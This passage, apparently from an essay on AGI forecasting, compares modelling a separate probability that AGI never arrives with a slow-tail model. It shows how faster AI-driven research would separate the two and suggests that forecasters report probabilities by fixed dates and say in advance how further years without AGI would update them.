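| As before | 17% | 17% |
| 10 times faster | 67% | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 95% | 68% |

At the old pace of research, no one could tell these forecasters apart this century, but the difference becomes large if AI speeds up AI research as much as it has sped up the solving of open problems. Under a slow tail, more effort can overcome any doubt about AGI, whereas an explicit "never" means that some doubt remains however much effort is added. A forecaster who can name a barrier that faster research would not remove, such as a permanent ban, therefore has grounds for a separate probability of "never". One who only thinks that AGI is very hard should use a slow tail and expect the doubt to shrink as research accelerates.

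AGI forecasters can report the chance of arrival by fixed dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100, under a stated definition and pace of research, whether their model gives "never" its own probability or uses a slow tail. The two models can agree on these figures, and we can check them against what happens. A forecaster whose model has a separate "never" can also report that probability and the barriers behind it. One whose model has a slow tail can report the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2100 as a single figure, without dividing it into "later" and "never".

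Anyone who reports a chance of "never" can also say in advance how ten more years without AGI would change it. In the first table, the chance would rise from 12.1% at the end of 2026 to 12.3% at the end of 2036 for the top row, and from 80% to 87% for the bottom row. Readers can then tell how much of the figure comes from the forecaster's opinion about barriers and how much from an assumption about speed.
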